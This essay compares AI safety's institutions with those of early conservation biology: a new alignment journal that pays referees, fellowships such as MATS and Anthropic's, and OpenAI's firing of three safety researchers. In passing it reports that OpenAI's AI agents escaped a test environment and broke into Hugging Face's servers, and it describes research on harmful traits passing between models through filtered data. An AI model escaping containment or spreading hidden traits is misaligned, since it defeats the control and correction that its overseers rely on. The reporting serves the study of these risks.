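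The journal's most unusual feature is its plan to pay referees, probably between $500 and $2,000 per review. One possible formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One referee would get about $300 more for writing a "reviewer abstract," a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it.

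The ODYSSEY trial suggests that at least part of this can work. Referees could earn up to $500, and the average cost was about $850 a paper. The founders had worried that authors and referees would fight over the reviewer abstracts, but very few did. The first reports arrived promptly, though later replies were slower. The organizers could not tell how much of the speed was due to the money rather than the conference deadline.

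Referees at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute often aren't allowed to accept payment, and neither are some foreign students. The journal will offer to donate their fees to charity instead, which its founders admit is a weaker incentive. The scheme therefore works least well for government scientists, whom conservation biology's journal also had trouble attracting.

The Alignment Journal will charge neither readers nor authors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the company NTT Research. The founders expect to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper on referees. If they published 34 papers a year, as *Conservation Biology* did at first, they would spend at least $100,000 a year before salaries. The journal will need continued funding,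 unlike *Conservation Biology*, which became a source of income that helped pay for the Society for Conservation Biology's other work.

The journal's scope is narrow. A paper should make a claim, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument, that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. The editors will consider rigorous experiments on misbehavior in advanced AI systems, but will normally reject tests of what a model can do and new benchmarks unless they include a theoretical advance. They are currently unlikely to review papers on AI governance, security engineering or the ethics of AI, though they welcome moral philosophy that bears on alignment.

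The Alignment Journal's editors are drawing a boundary between alignment and both the rest of AI safety and ordinary machine learning, which they think rewards higher scores more than understanding. Ehrenfeld set a broader scope for Conservation Biology, and about a fifth of its early articles covered policy, development, human use and ethics. The Alignment Journal's narrower scope should make refereeing more reliable, but officials who want to know how to regulate AI will find less to read in it.

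Theory may also be a risky specialty. Critics of conservation biology complained that it had too many models and too few data, and Shah made a similar complaint in London about alignment theory. The editors answer that other venues already publish plenty of experiments. The founders took roughly the same view of wildlife journals in the 1980s, but within two years *Conservation Biology* was printing many more studies of particular species.

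The journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint already, so it will mostly certify and explain papers that specialists could have read months earlier. Outsiders and hiring committees may still find the certification useful enough to justify the delay.

### Is safety now an ordinary subject?

The older computing societies now include safety in their conferences and journals. SaTML and the AAAI symposium are two examples. The ACM, the main society for computer scientists, also plans a conference on trustworthy AI in Washington in 2027, with six symposia and thirty tracks for emerging areas. An established IEEE journal has asked for papers on the safety and alignment of large language models for a special issue. It will take expanded conference papers if at least 30 percent of the technical content is new, which suggests that computer scientists expect to publish at conferences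 first.

Growth is easier to measure in the neighboring field of AI ethics. AAAI and the ACM jointly run a conference on AI, ethics and society, which began in 2018 with 57 papers as a small gathering attached to AAAI's main conference. It is now independent. In 2025 the organizers sent 748 papers out for review and accepted 238, or 32 percent (AIES, 2025). The conference's success shows that researchers can win acceptance for a subject of this kind through existing societies, though AI ethics had more support in universities than worries about superintelligence did.

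How accepted AI safety has become within machine learning depends a lot on how broadly it is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* proposes that it cover every effort to prevent harm from AI. That includes work on fairness, privacy and resistance to attack, and a machine learning researcher can build a conventional career on any of these. Work on keeping future systems under control when they are more capable than people is less fully accepted. The Alignment Journal's founders grant that machine learning conferences publish some strong safety and alignment papers, but think these conferences favor short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding and have trouble with work that goes beyond computer science.

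They have a journal to promote, so their testimony isn't neutral. Listing a topic in a call for papers is weak evidence in the other direction, because referees can still dislike the submissions. It would be more useful to know whether referees accept alignment papers as often as equally good papers on other subjects, but they disagree about which papers are equally good.

IEEE, the ACM and AAAI now offer machine learning researchers much the same thing *Ecological Applications* offered ecologists, a respectable place to publish without joining a new field. But conservation biologists already had their own society and journal when *Ecological Applications* appeared, whereas SaTML was three years old before the Alignment Journal had published anything. Researchers who might have supported a separate field may already be content to publish within their existing one.

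### Conservation biology as a model

AI safety's organizers do not seem to have modeled their institutions on conservation biology, and the comparison between the two fields appears to be new. People who build new fields do look at earlier ones, however. The post that traced AI safety to effective altruism was mainly about what supporters of AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems can be harmed, should learn from AI safety. Its writer thought AI safety had concentrated too much on training researchers.

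Some advocates for wild animals have thought carefully about conservation biology, though more as a field they might work within than as a model to copy. The Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit, wants scientists to study the welfare of individual wild animals, while conservationists mostly care about species and ecosystems. In *Beausoleil et al. show the value of collaboration*, the nonprofit judged that an academic field independent of conservation was unlikely in the near future, and recommended working with conservation scientists who already cared about animal welfare. Soulé's group had faced a similar choice with ecology and wildlife management, and decided that it could work independently of them.

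## Fellowships and university training in AI safety

Many AI safety researchers train in fellowships, which are paid research placements that last a few months and usually do not lead to a degree. Others study for a doctorate in an established subject such as computer science, and some do both. The fellowships grew large within about five years. Unlike conservation biology's Smith fellowships, they usually do not require a doctorate.

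### How MATS selects and trains fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs fellowships mainly in Berkeley and London. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead it, calls it the field's largest research fellowship. It began in late 2021. By 2025 it was running two cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. MATS counted 631 alumni by August 2026.

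The winter 2027 MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, starting on January 19. Applicants had until September 6 to describe their background, answer some questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experimental work then took one or two more tests of coding and research judgment. The remaining applicants applied to "streams," each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors could interview applicants or set them trial tasks before ranking them. Applicants also ranked the streams, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide on offers, which it planned to send by mid-November.

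MATS accepted about one applicant in 18 for summer 2026, down from a third in summer 2022. An unsigned analysis from May 2026, apparently by MATS (2026) itself, describes the 2026 selection. About 2,200 people applied, and AI language models screened and scored their applications. About 600 applications went to the mentors, who made roughly 120 offers.

The same analysis found that applications predict performance poorly. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. This is partly to be expected, because most people with low scores had already been rejected. But even the whole application explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A bad match matters less in a 12-week program than in a five-year doctorate, so MATS can probably tolerate this.

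MATS requires little or no coursework. Most fellows work on their own research project, which they plan with their mentor in the first few weeks. They also have a research manager on MATS's staff who checks on their progress and can help with anything from a stalled experiment to a conference submission. Fellows have to write a research plan and later present a poster. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits and government institutes.

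Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will get $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. The autumn 2026 cohort was shorter, with ten weeks scheduled from September 28 to December 4, and its fellows got $5,000 a month, according to MATS.

Twelve weeks is short for research, and for most fellows it is more like a trial period. They can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Approval depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. In January 2026 MATS reported that about 75 percent of fellows continued and extensions made up about 60 percent of the time fellows spent in the program. That implies an average stay of about 30 weeks.

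Kidd does not think AI safety research requires a PhD, and MATS says it wants people whom traditional routes overlook. Even so, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another unsigned analysis, shows that the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 percent over four cohorts, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44 to 35 percent. The accompanying commentary describes the opposite trend, toward fewer credentials. It may be based on the summer 2026 cohort, in which only 8 percent had doctorates. But the categories for that cohort add up to just 75 percent, so missing data may explain most of the drop.

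### Where MATS fellows go

MATS says that 75 percent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. In 2025 it reported 80 percent for those who had finished before that year. The small decline may only mean that newer alumni have had less time to find jobs. MATS placed more than 200 of the pre-2025 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and similar organizations. About 10 percent of alumni have co-founded a start-up or nonprofit in the field, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

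These numbers are impressive, but MATS's announcements don't explain how it arrived at them, and its surveys show how much the method can matter. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, by the forum writer utilistrutil (2024), reported that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Only 72 people responded, 46 percent of the alumni from the first four programs. If none of the others worked in the field, the true share would be about 36 percent. It was surely higher than that, but people who had left AI safety had less reason to respond.

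A survey in 2025 drew 123 responses. An unsigned summary, which also appears to come from MATS, warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. The results may not be reliable even as an upper bound. Of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort, 94 percent reportedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the figures contain an error.

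What counts as working in AI safety is also debatable. Three of the alumni in the 2024 survey said they were working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic, working at least partly on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Some would call this a loss to the field, while others would say that a safety-minded employee is useful anywhere in such a company.

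Earlier results were more mixed. MATS followed fellows who did an extension in the spring of 2024. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, but most of those seem to have been doing independent research, and only 6 percent, probably one person, had a job at a technical safety organization. Another 22 percent were doing a doctorate and 17 percent had not found work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow with that goal who had achieved it. Either such jobs take longer than five months to get or the market has since improved a great deal.

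We can't tell from these figures what the fellows would have done otherwise. A program that accepts one applicant in 18 will have talented alumni even if it teaches them nothing, much as Charles Wagley's students at Florida might have won some of their grants without his help. The alumni do think MATS helped. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said it improved their skills, 30 said it strengthened their résumé, 24 said it gave them professional contacts and 21 said it gave them a reference from their mentor. In the terms Blickley and colleagues used for conservation jobs, the fellowship provides both a skill and a signal to employers, and the signal seems to matter at least as much.

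Some AI safety researchers think this encourages shallow work. A fellow who needs a job or an extension is better off with a finished experiment than with three months of hard thinking that may lead nowhere. The worry is reasonable, but doctoral students also face pressure to publish, and an extension gives fellows more time for ambitious projects.

### Fellowships at companies and elsewhere

Anthropic started its fellowship program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. It now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them. Anthropic says more than 65 percent of fellows have published work from the fellowship.

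In one project, fellows studied how a trait can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Worse traits also spread this way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when the two models shared a base model. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from a handful of examples, and Anthropic made this a key part of its safeguards.

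More than 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety. The program is therefore partly a way to assess potential employees, and this extends beyond safety work. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems.

Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, pairs fellows with mentors for about six months. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, more than 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Mentors can use the program to recruit, as at Anthropic. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, worked with fellows on the owl project. He has recommended Astra to people who want to join his group and expected to hire some of them.

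The programs pay quite differently.

| Program | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Astra | About 6 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month |

The Anthropic stipend comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago listing for graduate students, and the Astra figures come from Constellation. A company can evidently pay more than a nonprofit to recruit the same people.

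SPAR is remote, lets people take part alongside a job or degree, and pays no stipend. This makes it much cheaper to expand, and it took about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort. SPAR is probably more useful for helping people find out whether they like the work than for training independent researchers.

OpenAI announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers on April 6, 2026. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, and its priorities include safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. A fellowship brings in new people and ideas, but fellows who leave after five months can't replace a permanent team.

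### Doctorates

University students often enter AI safety through an ordinary department. In April 2025 Stephen Casper was a doctoral student in computer science at MIT, in a group that works on alignment, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). Casper had earlier worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds IASEAI, supported Casper's doctoral work through its Vitalik Buterin Fellowship. By funding students this way, donors can bring a new subject into a department without persuading it to create a degree.

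Evžen Wybitul is studying for a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford, within a training center for "autonomous intelligent machines and systems," according to Oxford AIGI's *Evžen Wybitul*. Wybitul works on technical AI governance, or technical tools for overseeing AI. Neither student's degree has "AI safety" in its name. As with Florida's conservation certificate, this protects them if they later look for work outside the field.

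Doctorates and fellowships can overlap. Wybitul took part in MATS twice as a student, and Casper has led a MATS stream while working toward a doctorate. A student can therefore earn a degree at a university and get some of their mentoring elsewhere.

In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, starting in early 2027. MATS describes one track as a two-year staff position for people who want an alternative to a doctorate or postdoc. Another track is partly for professors who want to move into AI safety, perhaps during a sabbatical. The Residency is closer to a university post than a fellowship is, because it offers more time and independence, but it lasts at most two years and carries no academic credential.

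### Fellowships compared with graduate programs

| | AI safety fellowships | Early conservation biology programs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 10 weeks to 6 months, sometimes with an extension | About two years for a master's degree, longer for a doctorate |
| Source of money | Donors and AI companies | Universities, foundations, government and often students |
| Credential | None, but often a paper and a reference | A degree or certificate |
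| Content | Set by mentors around their own research | Set by professors, partly through required courses |
| Typical employers afterward | AI companies, safety nonprofits, government institutes | Universities, government agencies, conservation organizations |

Fellowships are much quicker to start than degree programs. An organizer needs mentors, an office and money, but not a faculty vote or the right to award degrees. Fellowships therefore avoid most of the obstacles that Susan Jacobson found in 1990. Anthropic went from a small pilot to more than 200 fellows in under two years. In conservation biology, the multi-university training initiative that began in 1988 took five years to reach 683 graduate students, even though it could build on existing departments.

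The remaining obstacle on Jacobson's list was money, and AI safety has far more of it. At the winter 2027 rates, 12 weeks of stipend and computing for one technical fellow can cost up to $67,200, not counting housing, meals and staff. A cohort of 120 such fellows would cost about $8 million. The whole five-year initiative for 36 universities cost $2 million, still well under $8 million after inflation. The $2 million understates the full cost of the university programs a little, because the universities were already paying the professors, whereas MATS has to hire its research managers.

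Fellowships are also cheaper for students. Wisconsin's conservation students had to find money for tuition, whereas MATS fellows pay nothing. With no tuition income, MATS depends on donors, especially the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

Machine learning changes so quickly that a doctoral student who chose a topic in 2021 could have found by graduation that the models in the original proposal were obsolete. A fellow can start on a problem that appeared a few months ago, with a mentor who works on the newest systems. But fellows do not necessarily get access to those systems. According to the University of Chicago's listing, Anthropic's fellows mainly use outside tools, such as open-source models and the interfaces that companies sell to the public. A university student with the same advice and about $15,000 a month could use the same tools.

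Alumni counts make fellowships look more productive than they are. MATS has trained more people in five years than Florida's conservation program has since 1980, but each for a much shorter time. If the average stay has always been about 30 weeks, its 631 alumni have spent roughly 360 years in the program in total, about the length of 70 five-year doctorates. This is still a lot of research for a young nonprofit. Whether 631 short placements are worth more than 70 doctorates depends on what the field lacks. Short placements are better for quickly finding capable people and moving them into jobs, while doctorates are better for producing people who can judge a difficult proof or spend years on a problem with no obvious solution.

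Doctoral programs also train future professors, who can each supervise new students for thirty years and teach hundreds of undergraduates who would never have applied to a fellowship. Stanley Temple, for example, supervised 46 graduate students at Wisconsin. Professors also help choose their department's new hires, so once a few of them work on a subject, the department is likely to keep teaching it. This is largely how conservation biology became a lasting field.

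Fellowships can also produce people who train the next cohort, though less reliably than universities do. MATS alumni helped found Apollo Research, and researchers from Apollo have since served as MATS mentors. But most of these mentors do it alongside their main job, and their employers can ask them to stop, whereas teaching is part of a professor's job.

Fellowships can also be narrow because fellows learn what their mentors do. If most mentors work on testing current language models, most fellows will learn to do that. Anthropic says openly that it chooses its fellows' subjects to fit its own priorities. Universities have their own biases, including a preference for work that other academics admire, and Reed Noss accused them of training conservationists too narrowly to get jobs. Fellowships carry nearly the opposite risk, that people learn exactly what today's employers want and little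 that would help them question it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers' dependence on their employers became a public issue in October 2026, about a week after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had entered the field by different routes. Korbak had a doctorate on aligning language models, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a former MATS fellow and a founding member of Apollo.

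Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was the technical contact.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not disclose the specific reasons.

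The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation but never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

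Both accounts could be partly true. The letter concedes that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, so Korbak could have acted in good faith and still crossed a line that the company considered clear. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since METR published a detailed report in August, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI had given it access. The three researchers OpenAI fired feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

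A tenured professor would have been harder to remove. Universities normally have to show cause and hold a hearing, whereas Korbak said the company called him into a meeting, told him it no longer trusted him, and had a security guard walk him out. But tenure protects a professor's salary without guaranteeing access to what the professor studies. Joel Berger and Carol Cunningham lost their funds and permits in Namibia after they published unwelcome findings about rhinos, and a professor who annoyed an AI company could similarly lose the use of its unreleased models. Without that access, a professor could not have done Korbak's part of the investigation.

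Fellows and doctoral students have neither tenure nor much access. If a doctoral student falls out with a supervisor, the department can find another, but a fellow who falls out with a mentor may lose a reference, the endorsement needed for an extension, and possibly a job.
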